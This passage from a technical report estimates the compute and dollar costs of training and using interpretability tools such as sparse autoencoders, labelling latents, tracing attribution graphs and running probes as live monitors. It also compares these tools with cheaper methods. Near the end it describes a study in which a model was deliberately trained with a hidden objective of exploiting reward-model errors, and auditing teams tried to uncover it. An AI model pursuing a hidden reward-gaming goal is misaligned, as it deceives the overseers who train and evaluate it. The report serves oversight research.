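of its former size. With four units of each type, eight scores produce 16 latents and the encoder does half the work. With eight of each it does a quarter, and with two of each there is no saving.

One test compared KronSAEs with TopK SAEs on the residual streams of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma 2 2B, using 16,384 to 65,536 latents and 250 million tokens. KronSAEs cut the encoder's arithmetic by more than 40% and lost less than 1% of explained variance. With ordinary code, the encoder's matrix appears in only three of the six matrix products, so total training compute would fall by about 20%. With sparse kernels, the encoder's forward pass is nearly all the remaining compute, so the total would fall by almost 40%.

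Kurochkin and colleagues emphasize interpretability and treat the saving as a side benefit. In automated tests, language models explained KronSAE latents at least as well as ordinary ones when $m$ was 2 or more. There was also less "absorption", in which a latent for words starting with L, for example, fails to activate on "lion" because a narrower latent activates instead. However, KronSAE limits what the SAE can learn, since every latent has to share its two parents with others in the same head. This constraint did little harm at 250 million tokens, but most SAEs in Gemma Scope were trained on 32 times as many. With more training data, a TopK SAE might outperform KronSAE because it doesn't have this constraint.

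### Training fewer SAEs

The easiest way to reduce training compute is to leave out layers, as McDougall and colleagues did for their widest SAEs and their crosscoders. They chose four layers in each Gemma 3 model, about 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the way through. In the 27B model, which has 62 layers, this takes about a fifteenth of the compute needed to cover every layer. It suits someone who wants to know which concepts are present partway through a computation, but not someone tracing how one layer's latents lead to the next layer's, because most of the layers are missing.

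Several layers can also share an SAE. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, observed that activations in neighbouring layers point in similar directions. They measure the average angle between the activations of each pair of layers and repeatedly merge the closest ones. They use the fewest groups that keep the average of each group's largest angle below a threshold. They train one SAE per group, drawing each activation from a randomly chosen layer in the group. The last layer gets its own SAE because its activations differ too much from those of the other layers.

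They tested this on three models from the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI released for this kind of work. They trained every SAE, shared or not, on a billion activations. For comparison, they also trained a separate, narrower SAE for each layer, using the same total compute as the grouped SAEs. The table gives the combined compute for harvesting and training.

| Subject model | Groups | One SAE per layer | One SAE per group | Saving | Unexplained variance, grouped | Unexplained variance, narrower SAEs |
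|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 6 | 1.34 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 0.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 42.5% | 10.8% | 11.5% |
| Pythia 410M | 9 | 4.73 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 2.21 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 53.3% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Pythia 1B | 6 | 12.48 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 5.77 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 53.7% | 18.2% | 18.8% |

Grouping raised the unexplained variance by about 1.5 percentage points compared with training a full-width SAE for every layer. For Pythia 1B, it rose from roughly 16.7% to 18.2%. Ghilardi and colleagues conclude that they saved up to half the training compute "without compromising reconstruction quality", which slightly overstates the result. Inserting the grouped SAEs' reconstructions raised Pythia 1B's prediction loss by 6.4%, compared with 8.1% for narrower SAEs. So for a team with only half the compute, sharing wide SAEs is better than training narrow ones, at least on these models. Automated interpretability scores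 were about the same for grouped and separate SAEs.

Grouping should also reduce storage. If three layers share an SAE, each layer needs to supply only a third of the activations, so the team can discard the rest as the model runs.

Ghilardi and colleagues tested only the residual stream, one ratio of latents to vector entries and one family of models, none with more than about a billion parameters. They also chose the angle threshold using results from the same three models. The residual stream is a favourable case because it is a running sum, so neighbouring layers share much of their content. Attention and MLP outputs don't accumulate this way, so there is less reason to expect them to be similar in neighbouring layers. Sharing a transcoder between layers is harder still, because it has to imitate one particular MLP.

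### Reusing finished SAEs

McDougall and colleagues started their crosscoders and CLTs from single-layer tools they had already trained. Those tools used Matryoshka training, which requires the first part of the dictionary to give a reasonable reconstruction without the rest, so the most important latents tend to come first. Joining the first latents from each layer left too many redundant ones, so they instead went through the layers in order and, for each latent they took, excluded the most similar latent in each later layer. The combined tool begins with many active latents, and training reduces the number over 50,000 steps.

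They report that this shortens training, since single-layer tools are faster to train and easier to spread over many chips, but they don't say by how much. As evidence, they show that one crosscoder's decoder directions stayed fairly close to their starting values throughout training. This could mean that the starting point was good, or that training settled near it and missed a better solution further away. Training a second crosscoder from random weights with the same compute would help to decide between the two.

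Short fine-tuning can also replace a compute-intensive kind of training. The ordinary training objective counts errors of the same size equally, even though some damage the subject model's predictions much more than others. End-to-end training corrects for this by inserting the reconstruction into the model and penalising changes in the model's output. For every token, the subject model has to run normally, run again from the SAE's layer upwards with the reconstruction in place, and pass gradients back through those upper layers. For an SAE halfway up the model, this takes about $4N$ FLOP per token. On Gemma 2 9B and 8 billion tokens, the total is 3.0 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or 6.5 times as much as training the SAE itself takes. Most of this computation can't be shared between SAEs, because each one changes the model's output differently.

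In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025), Karvonen tested a version that needs less compute. He trained SAEs in the ordinary way for 475 million tokens, added the end-to-end penalty for the last 25 million, and compared them with SAEs trained with the penalty throughout. He used SAEs with about 65,000 latents at four sparsity levels for Gemma 2 2B, and also tested the method on Pythia 160M. His conclusion is the paper's subtitle, *A Short Finetune Is All You Need*. In the Gemma 2 9B example, applying the penalty to only the last 5% of the tokens would add a third of the compute of the SAE's own training, instead of 6.5 times that compute. McDougall and colleagues used the method for only a few of the tools in Gemma Scope 2.

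### Whether an SAE survives an update

Developers revise their models often, so the yearly cost of a suite depends on how much of it they can reuse. The best-tested case is the step from a base model, which only predicts text, to the version tuned for chat. McDougall and colleagues made all the chat versions in Gemma Scope 2 by fine-tuning the base model's tools. They say earlier work at DeepMind found that few latents had to be restarted from scratch and that the latents stayed interpretable. Ghilardi and colleagues mention similar results for the first two generations of Gemma. One of those earlier studies, by Kissane and colleagues in 2024, qualifies the claim in its title, *SAEs (usually) transfer between base and chat models*.

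The saving depends on how much fine-tuning is necessary, and the Gemma Scope 2 paper doesn't give the number of tokens. The user prompts came from two public datasets, and the larger, LMSYS-Chat-1M, has a million conversations. At 1,000 tokens each, they would provide about a billion tokens, an eighth of what an SAE of ordinary width received in the first Gemma Scope. On that assumption, eight rounds of chat tuning would cost as much as training the suite again. (Generating the responses adds something, but the team has to do it only once for all the SAEs.)

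Tooling trained on one generation of a model generally can't be reused on the next. Gemma 2 9B has activation vectors of 3,584 numbers, while those of Gemma 3 12B, its nearest successor in size, have 3,840, so the old matrices don't fit. Even if the sizes matched, a new pretraining run normally starts from random weights, so the same concept will generally end up in a different direction. DeepMind had to train a complete new suite for Gemma 3. The full training cost therefore recurs with every new pretraining run, and a fraction of it with every fine-tuned version.

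Updates such as months of additional pretraining or long reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for solving problems, fall between these cases, and none of the tests above covers them. A developer can check with little compute whether an old SAE still reconstructs the new model's activations, but a low average error wouldn't prove that the SAE is still adequate. It might have no latent for a rare behaviour the model learned in the update and still score well on everything else. This is a problem for safety work because researchers often most want to find what an update changed.

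### How far the savings add up

Some of these methods can be combined. Kurochkin and colleagues combined their encoder with a Switch SAE at one layer of Gemma 2 2B, and the combination matched or outperformed the plain Switch SAE in most configurations. But the savings don't simply multiply, because none of the methods that speed up SAE training speeds up collecting the activations.

Training SAEs with 131,072 latents on the residual stream at all 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, each on 8 billion tokens, ordinarily takes 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP. Running the model to harvest activations takes another 1.5 × 10²⁰. If sparse kernels achieved their theoretical sixfold saving, grouping halved the number of SAEs and a factored encoder halved the remaining training compute, training would fall 24-fold to 0.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The total would fall only ninefold, because the harvest would stay the same and make up nearly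 two-thirds of what remained. The measured speedups from sparse kernels suggest that even ninefold is optimistic in GPU-hours.

It is also unclear whether the savings hold for large models. The work described here includes no Group-SAE results for models above about a billion parameters, and none for Switch SAEs, KronSAE or the short end-to-end fine-tune on models larger than Gemma 2 2B. The accuracy gap to TopK SAEs shrank with width for Switch SAEs and, at the middle layers tested, for KronSAEs, which gives some reason for optimism. But wider SAEs also need more training tokens, and these experiments used only 250 million to a billion. A developer considering one of these designs for a large model would first have to pay for a trial, though testing a single layer would be enough to show whether the loss of quality is acceptable.

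### Training the model to be readable

All these methods are used to interpret an existing model without changing it. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), a team at OpenAI, including Leo Gao, instead trained small language models to be easier to interpret. Almost all the weights in these models are zero, so each neuron is connected to only a few others. For a simple task, such as closing a quotation with the same type of quotation mark that opened it, the team then removed every part of the model the task didn't need. What remained was often small enough for a person to follow from input to output.

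The team reports that weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. GPUs are built for dense matrices and gain little from irregularly scattered zeros. Training Gemma Scope took about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B. Even at the lower figure of 100 times, training a weight-sparse model as capable as Gemma 2 9B would take as much compute as nearly 700 suites like Gemma Scope, and the model would also need extra compute every time it was run.

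The models in these experiments were also very small. The team found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, a tiny fraction of the size of a commercial model. They have some preliminary results from using a weight-sparse model to explain an existing dense one. If this worked, the developer could keep deploying the dense model and train the sparse one as a tool for interpreting it. The compute needed to train the sparse model could then be compared directly with the compute needed to train an SAE suite.

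## The cost of using the tools after training

Once an SAE is trained, users have to label its latents before using them to investigate particular answers or monitor the model while it runs. A basic label costs a small fraction of a cent, but tracing a single answer can take an expert several hours.

### Collecting examples

To label a latent, researchers need passages of text that activate it. Anthropic at first collected these with a single job. Its 2024 post on engineering challenges describes the system that replaced that job once there were millions of latents. The system uses 100 million tokens of text for which the model's activations are already stored, so the team doesn't have to run the model again.

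The work takes four passes. In the first, each job processes one slice of the text and one slice of the latents. For each latent, it keeps the $K$ tokens with the highest activations, plus ten times as many tokens sampled at random from those that activate the latent. The second pass merges these lists so that each latent has its strongest examples and a random sample from the whole text.

Readers also need to see how the latent responds to the words around each example. The activations for those words are scattered across the dataset, and in Anthropic's first version the jobs could not easily read only the parts they needed. The team therefore added a third pass, in which each job goes through one slice of the stored activations and copies the vectors needed for each group of latents into a separate file. In the fourth pass, the jobs read these files, compute the latents' activations on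 the surrounding words and write the data for a website.

Using the tools after training takes little arithmetic, so most of the difficulty is in moving data. For a million-latent SAE on Gemma 2 9B, running the model over 100 million tokens and computing every latent's activation takes about 2.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or under two hours on one H100.

The choice of text affects how many latents get any examples. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran Gemma Scope's SAEs with 131,072 latents over 10 million tokens, in passages of 256 tokens. On average, 15% of the latents at each layer never activated. The share fell to 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, and to 1% with short passages from a corpus closer to the training data. Most of the latents that were inactive in the first run were therefore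 not dead, and better-matched text would have activated them with almost no extra compute.

### Writing and scoring a label

Most automated labelling follows a method from OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023). GPT-4 read passages along with a neuron's activations and wrote a short explanation. It then used the explanation to predict the neuron's activation on each token of a passage, a step known as simulation. The explanation's score measured how well these predictions matched the real activations. OpenAI did this for all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, and the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. The team describes the procedure as "quite compute intensive" but gives no price.

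Simulation takes many tokens because the scoring model has to predict a value for every token. EleutherAI tried easier tests in 2024. In detection, the scoring model sorts passages by whether they activate the latent, as in Gemma Scope 2. In fuzzing, it decides whether the right words in each passage are marked. At July 2024 prices, simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $96,000 per million latents, and detection or fuzzing cost $2,540. EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million latents for GPT-2 would cost $8,500 with Claude or $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

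The $2,540 pays for testing each label on only five passages. Paulo and colleagues costed a more thorough test with 100 passages, which makes scoring far more expensive than writing. They put the cost of explaining a million latents with Llama 3.1 70B at $200, using 40 examples of 32 tokens for each latent. Scoring those explanations would cost $5,880 by detection and $6,760 by fuzzing. (The $200 looks low. The examples alone come to 1,280 tokens per latent, which would cost about $440 per million latents at the token price implied by the scoring figures.)

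A score costs about 30 times as much as the explanation it tests, but without one it is hard to tell good explanations from bad. Fuzzing and detection, the cheaper tests, seem to be about as good as simulation. Paulo and colleagues compared the scores with human ratings and found a rank correlation of 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. An even cheaper test, which compares numerical representations of the explanation and the passages, would cost about $500 per million latents, but its correlation was only 0.32. Using a stronger model to write the explanations made little difference, as those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored not much higher than those from Llama, and both were similar to a human's.

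Some latents are hard to explain from the text that activates them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words about reputation, although the passages that activate it have no simple pattern. To test an explanation of how a latent affects the output, researchers have to change the latent's activation and generate text with the subject model, so the compute required also depends on that model's size.

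### A million labels and a billion

The price of a basic label has hardly changed since 2024. EleutherAI put it at $160 per million latents using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. *Semantic Regexes* (2025), which compares labels written in a structured language with labels in ordinary prose, reports between $169 and $212 for the same model, depending on the method. Labels from the larger GPT-4o cost about 17 times as much.

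AI agents can also refine a latent's label through experiments. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes InterpAgent, which works in four rounds. In each round, it writes test passages, records how the latent responds, gets criticism from a language model and revises the label. On 26 latents, this took an average of 13 calls and about 17,000 tokens per latent. It cost $0.006 per latent with GPT-4o-mini, 34 times as much as a single attempt, and would cost up to about $0.125 with a frontier model.

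The table extends these figures to a million and a billion latents. The first three rows use GPT-4o-mini's price of $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, which is consistent with the costs reported in 2024 and 2025. The token counts for scoring come from Paulo and colleagues.

| Labelling method | Tokens per latent | 1 million latents | 1 billion latents |
|---|---|---|---|
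| One explanation, no score | 1,000 | $160 | $160,000 |
| One explanation, detection and fuzzing scores on 100 passages each | 38,000 | $5,900 | $5.9 million |
| One explanation, token-by-token simulation on 100 passages | 545,000 | $103,000 | $103 million |
| InterpAgent with GPT-4o-mini | 17,000 | $6,000 | $6 million |
| InterpAgent with a frontier model | 17,000 | Up to $125,000 | Up to $125 million |

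Labelling all of the more than 30 million latents in Gemma Scope would cost about $5,000 without scores and $180,000 with both detection and fuzzing scores. The larger sum is about what it would cost to train the whole suite on H100s rented at $3.99 an hour. About 70% of the scoring tokens could be read from a cache, and some providers charge less for cached tokens.

A team can also label latents only when they turn up in an investigation, which costs less than a cent per latent with a small model. But someone who wants to find every latent related to deception needs the labels beforehand.

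If token prices fell tenfold, a billion labels with both scores would cost about $590,000. The drop would probably have to come from newer models, since GPT-4o-mini's price seems to have stayed the same. Developers may prefer to spend the savings on better models or more tests.

Lower token prices wouldn't reduce the cost of collecting examples. With 100 latents active per token, Anthropic's 100 million tokens would provide an average of only ten examples for each of a billion latents, and the common latents would get most of them. Collecting 40 examples of a concept that appears once in a billion tokens takes about 40 billion tokens. Running an encoder with a billion latents on Gemma 2 9B's activations over that much text would take 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP, about two-thirds of the compute used to train the model. At $3.99 per H100-hour, this would cost around $800,000, which is more than writing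 and scoring all the labels would cost if token prices fell tenfold.

### Tracing one answer

An attribution graph shows which latents led the model to a particular output. Ameisen and colleagues build theirs with a CLT. The nodes are the latents active at each token, the tokens of the prompt, the possible outputs, and "error nodes" for what the CLT failed to reconstruct. Each edge shows how much one node directly adds to another.

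In one example, an 18-layer model completes the acronym in "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph connects latents for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to latents that promote their first letters, and connects those latents to the output.

To calculate the edges, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and the other nonlinear parts of the model fixed, which makes the remaining connections linear. They then run a backward pass from each node to find what contributed to it. The compute grows with the number of active latents, which is on the order of a hundred per token.

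They don't report the GPU time for a graph, but we can estimate it roughly. A 50-token prompt has about 5,000 active latents, each of which needs one backward pass. If each pass through Gemma 2 9B takes no more than $2N$ FLOP per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters, the graph takes at most 4.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, or 12 seconds on an H100 at 40% of its peak speed. That costs between one and two cents. Real programs may be much slower. Ameisen and colleagues limited one evaluation to 260 prompts because of the expense of generating graphs.

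Longer prompts need more passes, and each pass covers more tokens, so the cost grows with the square of the prompt length. At 10,000 tokens, the same calculation gives about 130 H100-hours, or $500. Researchers can avoid much of this cost by starting from the output and tracing back only through the most influential nodes.

Interpreting the graph takes far more effort. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning typically keeps about 10% of the nodes and one in 500 edges, and the remaining nodes account for about 80% of the influence on the output. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Ameisen and colleagues label the latents mostly by hand because they found human labels more reliable than automated ones. They then group latents with similar roles and suppress some of the groups to test whether the model responds as the graph predicts.

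In its 2025 summary of this research, Anthropic says understanding the circuits takes a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of only tens of words. At an assumed $150 an hour, three hours on one graph would cost $450, tens of thousands of times the estimated cost of the GPU time. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that a CLT with 5 million latents for Gemma 2 9B would take 3,844 H100-hours to train, or about $15,300 at $3.99 an hour. The cost of researchers' time would exceed that after about 35 graphs.

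Some of those hours produce no explanation. When Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it chose "B" because a latent for the token after "(B" was active. It didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct, because the method doesn't explain why the model attends to one token over another. In another case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and researchers couldn't trace what led the model to refuse because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes.

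Outside researchers no longer have to write their own circuit tracing software. Anthropic released a library that generates graphs for popular open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*, 2025), and the website Neuronpedia hosts an interface for exploring them. This saves set-up time, but users still have to interpret the graphs.

AI agents can do part of that work. At InterpAgent's reported prices, labelling the latents in a pruned 300-node graph would cost about $2 with GPT-4o-mini and less than $40 with a frontier model. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes several agents that do similar work on neurons. They divide an explanation into separate testable conditions and group these by meaning.

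Both systems explain one latent or neuron at a time, so the researcher must still work out how the parts of a graph fit together. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping of these parts, but no method covered all the cases they needed. Researchers could afford to have agents try, since the $150 cost of an hour of a researcher's time would buy about 20 million tokens at the frontier price implied by InterpAgent's costs. A person would still need to check the result, because even Anthropic's researchers mislabelled latents for simple addition when they relied only on examples of activating text.

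### Reading activations on live traffic

Monitoring a model in use adds compute for every token the model processes. An SAE's encoder uses $2dM$ FLOP per token and the model uses $2N$, so the encoder increases compute by a fraction $dM/N$. A linear probe increases it by only $d/N$.

The table gives the extra compute per token as a share of the model's forward pass. Kimi K2's share is based on its 32 billion active parameters.

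| Subject model | Linear probe | SAE, 131,072 latents | SAE, 1,048,576 latents | SAEs at every layer, 131,072 latents each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.00004% | 5.1% | 41% | 213% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.00002% | 2.9% | 23% | 179% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.000004% | 0.5% | 4.2% | 67% |

Processing a trillion tokens with Gemma 2 9B costs about $51,000 on an H100 that runs at 40% of its peak speed and costs $3.99 an hour. An SAE with 131,072 latents adds $2,600, one with a million latents adds $21,000, and a linear probe adds about two cents. These figures cover only the arithmetic. The developer also has to get the activations out of the serving software without slowing it down, which may well cost more than running the probe.

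When a model generates text, reading its weights from memory often limits its speed more than the arithmetic does. For a dense model, comparing the encoder with the model by memory gives much the same result as comparing them by arithmetic. At equal precision, the weights of the encoder with 131,072 latents take up 5.1% as much memory as those of Gemma 2 9B.

A monitor for a few known latents needs only part of the encoder. With JumpReLU, each latent's activation depends only on its own row of the encoder matrix and its own threshold, so computing it takes $2d$ FLOP, the same as a linear probe. Checking 100 latents on Gemma 2 9B would add 0.004% to the compute. Open-ended monitoring, where the developer wants to see any latent that becomes active, requires the whole encoder. So does any use of a TopK SAE, unless the developer converts it to fixed thresholds.

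Open-ended monitoring also produces a lot of data. If 100 latents are active per token and recording each one takes six bytes, monitoring a trillion tokens produces 600 terabytes. Storing that would cost about $11,000 a month at Google's list price, over four times as much as running the encoder. A developer could avoid much of this cost by recording only unusual activations, but would have to decide in advance what counts as unusual.

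The usual alternative is for a second language model to read the conversations. A monitor as large as the subject model roughly doubles the compute if it reads everything. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes in 2025 to detect high-stakes conversations, and report that probes use about six orders of magnitude less compute than language-model monitors. The formulas give a similar ratio, with a 9-billion-parameter monitor doing 2.6 million times as much arithmetic per token as a linear probe on Gemma 2 9B.

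Developers can combine the two by running a probe on everything and sending only suspicious conversations to a language model. Google DeepMind found in its 2026 work on probes for Gemini that this combination was accurate and required little compute. If the probe flags 1% of traffic and the second model is as large as the one being monitored, monitoring adds about 1% to the compute, nearly all of it for the second model. The added compute then depends mainly on how many harmless conversations the probe flags, so a more accurate probe could reduce the total even if it took a thousand times as much arithmetic to run.

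## Whether expensive tools find more than cheap ones

Using a linear probe instead of an SAE saves money only if the probe finds everything the SAE would have found. Three studies from early 2025 compared SAEs with cheaper methods on tasks where success can be measured, and the cheaper methods did better almost every time. All three used the Gemma Scope SAEs released by Lieberum and colleagues. The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows what to look for, but there is less evidence about that situation.

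### Detecting a known concept

Unlike a probe, an SAE is trained without labelled examples, but researchers still have to find which of its latents correspond to a concept such as harm. In these tests, they usually did so with the same labels the probe used. They picked the $k$ latents whose activations differed most between examples with and without the concept, then trained a small classifier, called an SAE probe, on those latents.

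*Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tested whether SAE probes do better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar text. There was good reason to expect that they would. An ordinary probe on Gemma 2 9B can use all 3,584 entries of the activation, so it may fit accidental patterns in its training examples. A classifier limited to a few meaningful latents should do this less.

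Probes were trained to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat-tuned Gemma 2 9B. The 4,046 training examples came from a public set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones. Some harmful requests included jailbreaks, texts designed to get around a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained a harmful text but only asked the model to count its words. The final test used 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks and disguises that were not in the training data.

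The researchers scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The linear probe scored 0.999 on unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE latent could fit even the training data. SAE probes with about 20 latents were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chat data closed only about half the gap.

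Part of the problem seems to be the information that the SAE discards. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations scored only 0.002 lower on familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones.

The two methods differ greatly in price. If the training prompts averaged 200 tokens, running Gemma 2 9B over all of them would take about 37 seconds on an H100 and cost about 4 cents at $3.99 an hour. Collecting activations for one SAE with 131,072 latents and training it costs about $535 at the same rate. Labels can also be expensive, but both methods needed them here.

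Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) asked the same question in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 datasets with tasks such as telling whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They looked for conditions that might favour SAEs: few training examples, very uneven classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data.

The main test imitates a practitioner who trains several classifiers, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and measures it on fresh test data. Adding SAE probes to five ordinary methods did not meaningfully improve results, even when examples were scarce or unbalanced. With plenty of balanced data, the procedure picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score was slightly lower than with the five methods alone.

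Ordinary linear probes did better on average than SAE probes when the labels were wrong or the test data had shifted. The two were compared directly in these cases because validation data would have been misleading. In one failure, an SAE latent that detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with a score of 0.99, scored only 0.64 on French sentences because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all.

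Wider SAEs didn't produce much better probes either, although the million-latent SAEs in Gemma Scope took 256 times as much compute to train as those with 16,384 latents. Kantamneni and colleagues also compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024. The newer ones did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported a small advantage for SAE probes in 2024, but their choice of baseline may explain it. Their SAE probes used the highest value each latent reached anywhere in the prompt, whereas most probes use only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues applied this method to 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes outperformed ordinary probes rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. The share fell to 8.7% when they gave the ordinary probes a better way to use the whole prompt, with learned weights for each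 token.

### Steering towards a concept

Researchers also steer models with SAE latents, adding a latent's direction to the activations while the model writes to try to make it talk about the corresponding concept. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with other steering methods and also tested how well each method detects concepts. It used two layers each of the chat-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Methods that needed training data got 144 examples per concept, mostly written by GPT-4o-mini or by the Gemma model itself.

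In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while the researchers steered it towards a concept. A language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, addressing the instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so an answer that fails on any one scores badly. The table gives averages over the four layers.

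| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, which trains a small addition to the model's weights | — | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained both to detect and to steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its published label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent chosen with the training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
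| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | — |

"Difference in means", which is about the simplest method possible, subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. It beat SAEs on both tests. The best method for steering was a prompt, written by a language model, that asked for the concept. This method requires no access to the activations.

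The linear probe, however, steers the model worse than an SAE latent does, even though it detects concepts almost as well as any method in the table. A direction can separate two sets of texts without being one the model uses to generate text. So the results don't support replacing SAEs with probes for every purpose.

The detection test was also fairly easy. A classifier that only counted words scored 0.914, so the vocabulary of the generated texts must often have been enough to identify the concept. The scores of 0.917 for the better-chosen SAE latents and 0.940 for the probe are therefore less impressive than they look.

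Wu and colleagues put the cost of ReFT-r1 at about $0.008 per concept. This roughly matches the price they give for generating 144 examples, so it probably leaves out GPU time. Harvesting activations for an SAE with 131,072 latents on Gemma 2 9B, training it and giving each latent a basic label costs about $556, or $0.004 per latent, which makes the SAE cheaper per direction. But a team that wants 500 particular concepts would spend $4 on examples for ReFT-r1 or $556 on the SAE, and the two methods cost the same only at about 70,000 concepts. This break-even point assumes that every latent is usable, which the scores give little reason to believe.

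SAEs may have done badly partly because of how Wu and colleagues picked the latents. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) reports that SAEs come close to LoRA on AxBench if a supervised procedure selects and labels the latents, which is an improvement on the 2025 result. But LoRA scored well below prompting in the original comparison, especially on the 9B model, and needing supervision to find the latents removes some of the reason for using an SAE.

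### How fair the comparisons are

In an exchange later copied to the forum LessWrong, Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, objected to the conclusions people drew from the probing results. He argued that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better probes. The experiments tested the hypothesis that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts, which could be false however good the SAE was.

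The tests also start from a human definition of the concept, and a probe is trained to match that definition. Another commenter pointed out that the model may use a slightly different concept of harm, one that matches the dataset's labels 98% of the time. An SAE that found the model's concept would score lower than the probe, even though researchers would learn more about the model from it.

And Smith and colleagues' SAEs had helped the probes they lost to. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed this and other differences in format before the final comparison. Without the SAE, the linear probe would presumably have learned the same quirks and done worse on new data. (They think they could plausibly have found the problem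 in other ways, given more time.)

In AxBench, an SAE could fail because its latent was badly labelled. An automated pipeline wrote the labels, and it tends to describe individual words and miss broader ideas. Wu and colleagues accept that this explains at least part of the poor result.

But some of the conditions favoured SAEs. AxBench took its concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope's own latents, so every concept had a latent that supposedly matched it. A list from elsewhere might have included many concepts with no matching latent. The scores also exclude the cost of training the SAEs. The researchers could download theirs for free, but a developer with a new model would have to pay to train a suite first.

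Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, was more critical in his exchange with Marks. He wrote that if SAEs are justified on practical grounds, they should work on tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have been happy with a result slightly below the linear probe's, but the size of the gap bothered him. It suggested that either the model doesn't represent harmful intent as a single concept or the SAEs had failed to learn it.

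### Looking for something nobody has named

Probes need labelled examples, so they can't help someone who doesn't know what to label. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic created this situation by training a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit known errors in the reward models that score answers during training. They challenged four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three succeeded, using methods that included SAEs, behavioural tests and searches of the training data. The fourth team, which had only an ordinary customer's access, failed.

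The game shows that SAEs can help investigators uncover an objective that nobody has described to them, but not that SAEs were necessary. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning, was a good baseline, and that training data was easier to understand without interpretability than his team had realised. SAEs could be more useful to an auditor who has the model's weights but not its training data.

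Calculating a cost per finding for the game would require the hours each team worked and a rule for dividing the cost of the SAE among everyone who used it. The result would still be the cost of only one discovery, in a model built to contain something to discover.

The cost of finding a fault in a dataset can be roughly estimated. Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a latent for punctuation could distinguish ChatGPT's text from human text with a score of 0.82, because the AI texts in that dataset tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They could have found this by running an ordinary linear classifier over 2.8 million tokens of general text and seeing where it responded most strongly. On Gemma 2 9B, that takes about two minutes on an H100 and costs about 14 cents.

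SAEs did better on CoLA, a standard dataset of sentences labelled grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent from a million-latent SAE seemed to detect bad grammar, and many of the sentences where its output differed from the label were ungrammatical. A vote among three language models on 1,000 sentences marked 25% of the labels as wrong. Logistic regression also flagged mislabelled sentences, but the single latent was considerably more accurate on them. This is one of the few cases in the study where an SAE outperformed the alternative.

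A developer may not need to train any SAEs to use them in this way. Smith and colleagues note that the aim is to learn about the data, so an SAE trained on a different model will do. A company could use the free SAEs for Gemma 2 to look for flaws in a large model's training data. But it wouldn't learn what its own model computes, which it would need to know to audit that model for deception.

Marks puts only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability in discovering problems nobody anticipated. He sees more value in addressing problems that people know about but can't isolate with data. His example is a classifier that guesses a person's profession from a short biography. If nearly all the nurses in the training data are women and nearly all the professors are men, it is hard to tell from the data whether the classifier is using profession or gender. A person can still read the labels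 of the classifier's latents and switch off the ones related to gender. Marks and colleagues reported success with this method in 2024.

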